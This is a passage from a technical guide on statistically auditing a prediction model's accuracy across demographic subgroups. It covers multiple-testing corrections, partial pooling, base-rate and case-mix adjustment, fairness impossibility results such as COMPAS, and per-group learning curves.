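| Equal sizes, 10% to 90% accurate | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
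| 10 to 90 people, 10% to 90% accurate | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Coverage exceeds 95% in the top two rows, probably because a variance can't be negative, so an interval can miss a true value of zero only by lying entirely above it.

The double correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset (records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database), and tested it on 30% of the records. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in sensitivity excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested real disparities, but the double-corrected intervals both included zero. That doesn't show that the sensitivities are equal, since the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

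### Deciding which groups to flag

A variance summarises all the groups at once, so it can hide a single bad one. If 99 groups have a true accuracy of 80% and one has 60%, the true variance is 0.0004, while the measured variance changes by chance by about 0.00045 from one evaluation to the next. To find the bad group, the evaluator has to test each group separately. But 100 significance tests at the 5% level will produce about five significant results even if all the groups are equal.

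The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. It also reduces power. With 100 groups, a gap must reach 3.48 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96, and the minimum detectable gap rises from 2.8 to 4.3 standard errors. For a group of 50 compared with a fixed benchmark of 80%, that means a rise from 16 to 24 points. The evaluator would need about 2.4 times as many people in each group to bring it back to 16 points.

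The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that the evaluator flags wrongly. The evaluator sorts the p-values of all m groups from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × 5%

and then flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0013, 0.0019 and 0.0024, and all the others are above 0.05. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025, so the procedure flags five groups. Bonferroni would flag only one.

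Which of these is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly certifying a model as adequate for a group does more harm than wrongly flagging the group. They therefore control the false discovery rate for flags but require all the certificates to be correct at once with, say, 95% confidence. They bootstrap the largest error across all the groups and widen every group's bound to allow for it. Unlike Bonferroni, this method accounts for overlap between groups such as women and women over 60, which share some people and therefore some sampling error. The guarantee applies to large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should have held together in 90% of audits did so in 84% when there were 100 test cases, and in about 90% when there were 1,600.

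Cherian and Candès tested their flagging method on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using the records of 6,781 people. They compared about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk) was more than 5 points above the average. Earlier work had found that this rate was higher for African-American defendants than for White defendants. Cherian and Candès traced this disparity to younger African-American defendants, but they also flagged nearly every other group under 25, so a comparison by race alone would have missed much of the pattern.

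Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, also test whether each gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. Their certification test, combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits false flags among groups that don't overlap. They also offer more sensitive tests for early screening, but the most powerful of these is hard to recommend because part of its statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about the gap. With their settings and large samples, it behaves like an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level plus an unrelated 5% chance of a false alarm, so the false alarm rate for a group exactly at the tolerance is 12.6%. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would catch more real violations and raise fewer alarms about groups well within the tolerance.

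### Borrowing strength from other groups

After all this testing, the evaluator still has only a very rough estimate of accuracy in each small group. Some organisations respond by leaving small groups out of the results they report. According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), the OECD requires at least 30 students from 5 schools before it reports a group's results in PISA, its international school assessment. Rules like this prevent people from overinterpreting noise, but they also keep small groups out of policy discussions.

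Partial pooling is an alternative. It pulls each group's measured accuracy towards the average, and it pulls harder when the group is small:

pooled estimate = w × group's measured accuracy + (1 − w) × average accuracy

w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

Lum and colleagues' correction estimates the true variance used here. Suppose that variance is 0.0025, the average accuracy is 80%, and a group's measured accuracy is 60%. The pooled estimate is 77% if the group has 10 people, 71% if it has 50, and 63% if it has 400. (These figures use 80% accuracy to calculate the sampling variance for every group.) For groups of 50, pooling reduces the typical error from 5.7 percentage points to 3.7. If the true variance is zero, w is zero and every group's pooled estimate is the average accuracy.

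Structured regression, proposed in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, predicts a group's accuracy from its attributes rather than from the average of all groups, which is often a poor guide to a particular one. For the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes test set, it draws on the results of other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The prediction is the sum of a baseline, an effect for each attribute, effects for explanatory factors such as previous hospital visits, and an adjustment for that exact combination of attributes. A penalty on the size of the effects keeps most of the adjustments small. With no penalty, the method returns the measured accuracies unchanged, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same figure. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to part of the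 data and checks it on the rest, sets the penalty between these extremes.

The researchers drew repeated samples of 5,000 hospital admissions from a pool of 73,988, so they could compare each estimate with the accuracy in the full pool. For groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression and two simpler pooling methods all gave much more accurate estimates than the measured accuracies alone. The intervals improved less. Structured regression narrowed them by up to 20%, about as much as testing 56% more people would.

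The regression can also test whether the error rate for a combination of attributes differs from what the attributes' separate effects would predict. In an audit of five speech recognition systems, the same researchers tested this for combinations of race and gender, such as Black men. They found a difference when they treated 4,282 audio clips as independent. But the clips came from only 105 speakers. When the researchers averaged each speaker's results, they found clear effects of race and gender but no evidence of an additional effect for the combinations.

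*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar additive structure but estimates from the data how much each attribute, and each combination of attributes, tends to matter. It beat structured regression on two of three datasets and did about as well or better on the third. It can also use data from other organisations that use the same model, which need to share only their group averages and sample sizes. In a test that treated 50 US states and territories as separate organisations with small samples, sharing these figures roughly halved the typical error compared with using the measured accuracies alone.

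Pooling alone doesn't always help much. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, using about 27 questions for each. The typical error was 8.2 points without pooling, and pulling the estimates towards a common average barely reduced it, presumably because the task types differed too much to be informative about one another. Taking into account how many earlier models had answered each question correctly brought the error down to 6.1 points. Grouping related tasks reduced it to 5.9.

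The best method varies between datasets, so Kawano and colleagues also devised a score for choosing one. To compute it, they fit each method to part of the sample, compare its estimates with the held-out results, and subtract the error due to noise in those results. In their tests, choosing by this score worked about as well as using a separate validation sample of the same total cost.

### How pooling can hide a group

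All these methods assume that groups resemble one another once the model has accounted for their known differences. Most also assume that the remaining differences follow a bell curve. Kawano and colleagues point out that mistaken assumptions harm estimates for small groups the most, because those estimates rely most on data from other groups.

Suppose a group of 50 has a true accuracy of 60%, while the other groups average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Under the bell-curve assumption, a group that far from the average would almost never occur. Its pooled estimate will average 71%, and the usual 95% interval around that figure runs from 64% to 79%. Over many repeated tests, such intervals would miss the true 60% about nine times in ten. Coverage across all 100 groups could still be close to 95%, because the method works well for the other 99.

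Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the estimates "towards *less disparity*" and can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. Medical researchers have the same concern about clinical trials. According to *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), the bias is expected to be larger in subgroups whose true treatment effect differs from that of the whole population. An audit is meant to find groups that differ from the average, so an evaluator should report each group's measured accuracy and its own interval alongside the pooled estimate. For a group of 50 with a measured accuracy of 60%, that interval runs from 46% to 74%, which is wide but excludes the average of 80%.

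### Confirming groups found by searching the data

The methods above work best when the evaluator has chosen the groups in advance. But the attribute that matters may not be in the records, so some evaluators use an algorithm to search for groups on which the model does badly. This search creates a winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that when a subgroup is chosen for its extreme result, its estimate is biased towards the extreme, and an ordinary confidence interval will contain the true value less often than it should. In the example with 100 equal groups, the worst had a measured accuracy of about 65%. If the evaluator tested another 50 people from that group, the expected accuracy would be 80%.

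A Bonferroni correction is hard to apply here because the search may consider a vast number of groups. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test data, using one part to find a short list of groups and the other to test them. Splitting the data in half makes the standard errors about 41% larger. Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for the winner's curse in randomised experiments, finds that when the groups' true averages are equal or close, cross-fitting reduces bias the most and a bootstrap correction has the smallest mean squared error.

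Bissoto and colleagues split their data this way to search for hidden subgroups in chest X-rays. They fitted a clustering algorithm to 22,263 validation images, using the heart-enlargement model's predictions and a separate general-purpose model's description of each image, but not the diagnoses. They then assigned 22,281 test images to the resulting 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes such as age and race. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the test set.

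Chance can't explain a range that wide. The smallest group had 223 images, and even if all 15 groups had been that small, the expected range from sampling noise would be only about 8 points. Chance also can't explain the most striking result in an earlier version of the work, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), in which a model for detecting skin cancer was right about only 5% of the 738 images in one group. That study also divided the skin images by patient, so no patient's images appeared in both parts.

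But fresh data only guard against chance. In the X-ray group with 61% accuracy, the model flagged 98% of the images, whether or not the patient had an enlarged heart. Since 61% of the patients had one, its accuracy had to be about 61%. The clustering algorithm used the model's predictions, so it mostly grouped images that the model had flagged. The gap would probably recur in another sample from the same hospital, but it doesn't identify a kind of patient for whom the model works badly. Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded characteristic that explained the group.

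Comparisons chosen after seeing the test results need confirmation too. Bissoto and colleagues point to two pairs of groups that had similar recorded characteristics but different results, and suggest that experts look for the missing explanation. One pair differed by 6 points in accuracy, which is roughly five standard errors. The other differed by 24 points in sensitivity, but one group had so few true cases that the gap is only about 2.5 standard errors. Fifteen groups form 105 pairs, so a gap of 2.5 standard errors could easily arise by chance.

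## Removing the effect of base rates and case mix

A gap that exceeds chance may still come from the groups' make-up rather than from how well the model works on them. Group B may contain a larger share of the kinds of cases that the model gets wrong in every group. The evaluator can check this by recalculating the gap as if both groups had the same make-up. It makes sense to adjust for the base rate first, because that takes only arithmetic.

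### Accuracy at a shared base rate

In case 1, base rates account for the whole five-point gap. To adjust for them, the evaluator keeps group B's sensitivity and specificity in the accuracy formula and puts in group A's base rate:

group B, base rate 40%: 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.85
group B, if its base rate were 20%: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.90

The adjusted accuracy matches group A's 90%. The adjusted gap still needs an interval, here 2.7 points either side of zero. In cases 2 and 3 the base rates already match, so the adjustment changes nothing.

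If sensitivity and specificity differ between the groups, the accuracy gap at a shared base rate depends on which rate the evaluator picks. The X-ray model was 87% accurate for White patients and 83% for Black patients, with base rates of roughly 14% and 20%. At a shared base rate of 14%, the figures would be 87% and 85%. At 20% they would be 84% and 83%, and at 50% they would be 68.5% and 74.5%, making the model more accurate for Black patients. The gap reverses because the model has higher sensitivity but lower specificity for Black patients, and a higher base rate gives sensitivity more weight. An evaluator should therefore state the shared base rate and report each group's sensitivity and specificity.

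### Why precision still differs

Case 1 looks fair by some measures once we adjust for the base rate, but precision, the share of flagged people who truly have the outcome, still differs between the groups. In group A, 1,400 of the 1,800 people flagged complete the course (78%), and in group B, 112 of 124 do (90%). Flagged people in group B are more likely to complete the course because a larger share of that group does. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but precision falls from 89% to 0.8% as the base rate drops from 50% to 0.1%.

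The developer could lower the threshold for group B until its precision was also 78%. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, this would raise group B's sensitivity to about 89% and lower its specificity to about 83%. The two groups would then have the same precision, but their error rates would no longer match.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that no choice of threshold avoids this. For any group with base rate p,

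false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

where the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. For group A this gives 0.25 × 0.286 × 0.70 = 0.05, as it should. If two groups have the same precision and the same sensitivity, their false positive rates must be in proportion to p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 in group A and 0.67 in group B. So when base rates differ and precision is equal, sensitivity and the false positive rate cannot both be equal. The formula leaves one useful exception, a model that never raises a false alarm.

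This result explained a public dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that the program labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that the program's precision was about the same for both groups. Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With equal precision and equal sensitivity, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, the program would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

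Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome
- the same average score in both groups for people who don't have it

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the inputs allow perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

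p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

where x is the average score of people with the outcome and y is the average for everyone else. It follows that y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If x is 0.6 in both groups, y must be 0.10 where the base rate is 20% and 0.27 where it is 40%. The two values of y can match only if the base rates match, or if x is 1 and y is 0.

Relaxing the three conditions doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the conditions hold approximately, either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Equal base rates only make the conditions compatible. A model can then meet all three by giving everyone the base rate as a score, which is useless.

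The same conflict arises in Case 1. Suppose completers have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do non-completers. If the scores are calibrated for group A, then 53% of the people in group B with a score of 0.3 will complete the course. (Psychological testing has a similar conflict between equal measurement and equal prediction.) An evaluator who calculates enough measures on groups with different base rates will always find a gap in at least one measure, so a gap is not in itself evidence of a defect.

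### Which measures move

Baygin and colleagues find that 11 of 22 measures change when only the base rate does, and the other 11 do not. The table lists the most common of the 22, along with some measures that use the scores directly.

| Measure | Meaning | Changes with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Shares of positives flagged and of negatives left unflagged | No |
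| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | No |
| AUC | Chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it | No |
| Accuracy | Share of cases the model gets right | Yes |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have the outcome | Yes |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision averaged over the possible thresholds | Yes |
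| Brier score and log loss | Penalties for predicted probabilities far from the outcome | Yes |

Developers often use the area under the precision-recall curve to choose between models when the outcome is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that this metric favours groups with higher base rates when the difference in base rates is large enough. A developer who maximises it will tend to improve the model mostly within the high-base-rate group.

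The measures marked "No" are stable only if people with the outcome are equally easy to recognise in both groups, and people without it are too. Often they aren't. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease that people have if some quantity, such as blood sugar, is above a cut-off. The test measures that quantity with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. They simulated the same test in two populations, each with 20% of people having the disease. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in one population, and 98% and 99% in the other, where fewer people were near the cut-off.

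Real medical tests vary in this way too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the base rate. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of base rate. Over a 20-point difference like the one in case 1, specificity would fall by 2 to 10 points.

An evaluator can't rule out case mix by switching to a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. Bissoto and colleagues found that base rates in their 15 groups of chest X-rays ranged from 8% to 61%, which could explain some of the variation in accuracy. They correctly point out that base rates can't be the whole explanation, because AUC also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89, and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. But some groups may have had more borderline cases, and sensitivity would have varied simply because the clustering used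 the model's own predictions.

A group's measured AUC can be compared with the AUC that the model would have in that group if all its predicted probabilities were right. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes how to calculate this benchmark. In the earlier example, one group has chances of 10% and 90%, and the second has chances of 30% and 70%. If each group divides evenly between its two chances, the expected AUCs are 0.90 and 0.70. If the measured AUC in the second group is 0.70, case mix explains the difference. If it is 0.62, the 0.08 shortfall suggests that the model fits that group badly.

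### Comparing groups at equal case mix

For accuracy and most other measures, the evaluator can adjust for case mix by reweighting. Suppose the course model's results look like this when the evaluator separates returning students, whose past records make them easy to predict, from first-time students, who are hard:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returning students | 7,600 of 8,000 right (95%) | 259 of 280 right (92.5%) |
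| First-time students | 1,400 of 2,000 right (70%) | 81 of 120 right (67.5%) |
| Everyone | 9,000 of 10,000 right (90%) | 340 of 400 right (85%) |
| Everyone, at group B's case mix | 87.5% | 85% |

The evaluator first chooses the variable to hold fixed, here whether someone is a returning student. This choice matters most and is best made before seeing the results.

The next step is to reweight one group to match the other. Returning students make up 80% of group A and 70% of group B, so each of them in group A gets a weight of 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. First-time students make up 20% and 30%, so each of them gets 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Group A's weighted accuracy is

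(7,600 × 0.875 + 1,400 × 1.5) / (8,000 × 0.875 + 2,000 × 1.5) = 8,750/10,000 = 87.5%

Comparing this with group B's 85% shows that case mix accounts for 2.5 points of the original 5-point gap. The other 2.5 points remain between students of the same type.

The last step is to calculate an interval for the adjusted gap. The gap is 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the interval runs from −0.9 to 5.9. The original gap was significant, but the adjusted one is not. The minimum detectable gap was 4.8 points, so the test had little chance of detecting a gap of 2.5. The evaluator can say that case mix explains part of the original gap, but not that it explains all of it.

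With many variables, there are too many combinations to tabulate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get the weights from a second model, which tries to tell from people's inputs which of two populations they come from. Their method gives the most weight to people whom this second model can't confidently place, since these are the kinds of people that both populations contain. It then splits the gap into three parts. In the course example the shared mix is 76% returning students, and the parts are:

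- 1.1 points from moving group A to the shared mix
- 2.5 points from comparing the groups at that mix
- 1.4 points from moving from the shared mix to group B's own

Cai and colleagues designed the method for models that perform worse in a new population than in the one they were trained on, and tested it on census data where they had caused the drop in performance themselves. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict who had a job, without using education as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to a different relationship between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They trained another model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed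 the drop mostly to kinds of people who were rare in the training data, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.

Reweighting works only where the groups overlap. If some kinds of people appear only in group B, reweighting group A cannot account for them. If they are rare in group A, the few who are there get very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. The shared mix avoids extreme weights by concentrating on comparable people, but the result applies only to them. Checking how easily the second model distinguishes the groups helps show whether they overlap enough to trust the comparison.

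The interval should also include the uncertainty from estimating the weights. A bootstrap does this if it refits the second model on every resample. Keeping the weights fixed is much quicker but leaves that uncertainty out.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Choosing what to hold fixed requires some idea of why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four situations. In the first two, the inputs influence the outcome.

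Covariate shift means that the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome. For example, Group B might have more first-time students, but first-time students with the same record do equally well in both groups.

Outcome shift means that the groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs go with different chances of the outcome in each group. The earlier example of offline study in group B would be outcome shift if both groups logged in to the course website equally often.

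In the other two situations, the outcome influences the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Label shift means the disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both. Presentation shift means the disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms, for example mainly chest pain in men and mainly tiredness in women.

A variable explains an accuracy gap between two groups if the gap disappears when the variable has the same distribution in both. The next table shows which variable explains the gap for the best possible model, depending on whether the model uses group membership as an input.

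| Situation | Explains the gap if the model doesn't use group | Explains the gap if the model uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, or the score | Inputs, or the score |
| Outcome shift | None of these | The score |
| Label shift | The outcome | The score |
| Presentation shift | None of these | The score |

Case 1 fits label shift. Its gap disappeared when the outcome was held fixed by giving both groups the same base rate. If the developer then let the model use group membership, that adjustment would stop working, because the model would treat people with the same inputs differently by group. Mixtures of shifts behave like outcome and presentation shift, so if the model doesn't use group membership, neither the inputs nor the outcome alone will explain the gap.

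To test these predictions, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble each group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. The weights can't become extreme, but the population includes the group itself, which shrinks the difference. If half the people of every kind belong to the group, the method shows only half the gap between the group and everyone else.

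They simulated each situation with one input and two groups, using 50,000 cases to train the models and 20,000 to test them. The results generally matched the theory. For models that didn't use group, holding the input fixed removed the differences in log loss only under covariate shift, and holding the outcome fixed removed them only under label shift. Adding group to the model improved its predictions in every situation except covariate shift. But when the groups' inputs barely overlapped, holding the input fixed appeared to explain the gap even though the inputs also had a different relationship to the outcome in each group. This happened because the input in effect identified people's group, and very few people in one group had inputs similar to those in the other.

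With real data, the evaluator doesn't know in advance which situation applies and has to use the comparison to test for it. Pfohl and colleagues used California census records for two tasks, dividing people into six racial and ethnic groups. The first task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the base rate ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for White people. Inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained much of the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity as an input helped only slightly. Both results are roughly what one would expect under covariate shift. The second task was to predict which people with low incomes had public health insurance. For this task, the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

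One group in the income task didn't fit the pattern. It combined several small populations and had 8,910 members out of about 950,000. The same score corresponded to a different outcome rate in this group than in the others. Adding group membership as a model input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted the group badly because the group was so small, which would make this a case of training-set scarcity.

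### Why the best model is usually unequal

Even the best possible model has irreducible error, and the amount usually differs between groups. If someone's chance of completing the course is r, the best guess is right with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, and the model's accuracy in a group is the average of these probabilities over its members. Suppose that, in both groups, returning students have chances of either 5% or 95% and first-time students have chances of either 30% or 70%. The best possible model is then right about 95% of returning students and 70% of first-time students. If 80% of group A but only 60% of group B are returning students, the model's accuracy is 90% in A and 85% in B.

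Sensitivity and specificity are no more likely to be equal. In the label shift simulation, half of one group had the outcome and a tenth of the other did, but the outcome affected the input in exactly the same way in both. The best model that uses group flags anyone whose chance is above 50%, and we can calculate how it would perform:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |
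| Sensitivity | 84% | 46% |
| Specificity | 84% | 98% |

The model misses more than half of the positives in the second group because a case there needs stronger evidence to bring its chance of being positive above 50%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but cause more mistakes overall.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision rule treats two groups alike depends on the people at the threshold. Error rates average over everyone on either side of it, so they also vary with how risk is distributed in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model to the Broward County data to predict arrests for violent crime. In those data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. The model's AUC was almost the same for the two groups, at 0.76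 and 0.75, but a single threshold produced a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

They then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average score. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. A developer could therefore pass a test of equal false positive rates by making the model almost useless for one group.

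### Objections to adjusting

The variable held fixed may itself be part of the unfairness. Suppose that many people in group B count as first-time students only because the university lost their records when they transferred. Adjusting for student type would then explain away a gap that the lost records caused. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) makes the general point that a fairness test can miss discrimination if it conditions on a good proxy for group membership.

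*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) draws on an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that race and gender cannot be varied while everything else about a person stays the same. Someone's education and work history may be part of what it means to belong to a group in a given society, so a comparison that holds them fixed leaves out much of what the evaluator wanted to study. This is a strong objection to treating an adjusted gap as a measure of unfairness. It matters less if the aim is to locate the errors, because knowing that they are concentrated among first-time students is useful whatever the reason people are in that category.

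No statistical rule determines which variables are legitimate to adjust for. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) notes that physical strength might be a legitimate factor in hiring for a physical job but not in other uses. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) tries to avoid this choice by adjusting only for risk, for instance by testing whether Black and White loan applicants with the same risk of default are equally likely to get a loan. The counterpart for an accuracy gap is to compare groups at equal scores, but that comparison is only as good as the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that rates applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy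 Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A comparison at equal scores would not reveal this problem.

A gap that remains after adjustment can also have more than one explanation. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. The remaining gap might come from the program, but Black and White defendants with similar records may also reoffend at different rates. In that case, according to the false positive formula, there would still be a gap.

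Pfohl and colleagues concede that under covariate shift, any model that doesn't use group passes the comparison at equal inputs, however bad it is. This is the most serious problem for someone trying to detect data scarcity. In our example, the model is right about 95% of returning students and 70% of first-time students in both groups, and we assumed that 70% was the best anyone could do. But the results would look the same if first-time students were scarce in the training data and a properly trained model could get 90% of them right. With that model, accuracy would rise to 94% in group A and 93% in group B, and the gap would shrink from five points to one. Holding student type fixed can't distinguish the two situations, because the model is equally bad at predicting first-time students in both groups. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to find out whether the errors are irreducible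 or would fall with more training data.

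## Finding out whether more training data would close the gap

The most direct way to find out whether more training data would reduce errors is to train the model on different amounts of data and see how each group's errors change. This requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, so an outside evaluator will often need the developer's help.

### What each part of the error responds to

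Using a formula adapted from Chen, Johansson and Sontag's *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Petersen and colleagues divide a group's expected error into irreducible error, error from an ill-suited model, and variance across training sets. The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in these parts, and each part has its own remedy.

More training cases reduce variance, which here means how much a model's predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample, not how widely outcomes scatter around the predictions within a group. Irreducible error falls only if the developer adds inputs that distinguish people better. Error from an ill-suited model calls for a different kind of model. For example, a linear model may fit a group whose members all lie on a short stretch of a curve, but not a group that is more spread out.

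The three parts add up for squared error but interact for accuracy. For someone with a 60% chance of completing the course, the best guess is that they will complete it, which is wrong 40% of the time. If 80% of possible training sets lead the model to that guess, the expected error for this person is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, and more data should bring it closer to 40%. But if the model is ill-suited to such people, perhaps only 30% of training sets lead to the best guess. The expected error is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54%, and more data may push it towards 60% as the model makes the worse guess more consistently.

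### Why irreducible error is hard to pin down

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The developer retrains the model on many resampled training sets and measures how much the predictions for the same people change.

Irreducible error is much harder to estimate, because each person has only one outcome. Someone who completes the course may have had a 60% chance of doing so, or a 99% chance. The evaluator could only tell which from other people with the same inputs, and with dozens of inputs there may be none. The evaluator therefore has to assume that people with similar inputs have similar chances, and the estimate depends on what counts as similar.

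Chen and colleagues got conflicting results when they estimated the irreducible error in predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares each person with the most similar people in the data, gave 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. A method based on the distance between high and low earners' inputs gave 0.1% to 4% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two ranges don't overlap for either sex, so at least one method must be wrong.

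A better estimate is possible when many people have labelled each image. If 30 of 50 people see a tumour in an image, the chance of that label is about 0.6, and the irreducible error for the image is about 0.4, the smaller of the two labels' chances. Averaging over many images gives an estimate for the whole set. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that this estimate is never too high on average, provided the labellers' answers follow the true chances. With one label per image the estimate would always be zero, but they show that for 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, it is too low by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

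That condition often doesn't hold. On the same images, this method estimated an irreducible error higher than the error rate of an existing model, which is impossible for a true minimum. The people who supplied the 50 labels had seen shrunken versions of the images, so they were less certain than the original labels warranted. The method can't be used for a task like predicting course completion, since nobody takes the same course 50 times under the same conditions.

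Calibrated scores give only an upper limit on the irreducible error, so the evaluator can't use the model's own scores as the true chances either, even if they are calibrated. The calibrated but useless score of 0.2 for everyone in group A would imply an irreducible error of 20%, although the course model already gets only 10% of the group wrong.

Comparing two models avoids the problem, because irreducible error is the same for every model that uses the same inputs and cancels out when you subtract one error rate from the other. If a more flexible model reduces group B's true error rate by three points, at least three points of the original error were reducible. But if several models all stop at 15% error, the remaining error isn't necessarily irreducible, because a better model may still exist.

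### Drawing a learning curve for each group

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training cases. To project an accuracy gap, the developer draws one for each group:

1. Set aside test cases from both groups and never train on them.
2. Draw training sets of increasing size from the remaining data, with many different draws at each size.
3. Train the model on each set, readjusting its settings for each size, and record the error in each group.
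4. Fit the formula error = floor + a × n^(−b) to each group's average errors, where n is the number of training cases from that group.
5. Subtract one curve from the other to project the gap at larger sizes, and repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples of the data to get an interval.

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data from the same source, so a high floor means more data won't help much. Because the floor includes both irreducible error and error from an ill-suited model, it doesn't show whether to look for new inputs or a new model.

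In case 2, where group B was scarce in the training data, suppose the group's curve is

error = 0.10 + 0.5/√n

With 100 training cases from group B, the group's error is 15%, which matches the 85% accuracy in the test. It falls to 12.5% with 400 cases, 11% with 2,500 and 10.5% with 10,000. Group A's error is 10%, so 10,000 cases would leave a gap of half a point. The gains shrink quickly because halving the gap takes four times as many cases. The first 300 extra cases narrow it by 2.5 points, while going from 2,500 to 10,000 narrows it by only half a point.

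A group with the error curve 0.14 + 0.1/√n would also have an error of 15% at 100 cases. But 10,000 cases would only reduce it to 14.1%, so collecting them would mostly waste money.

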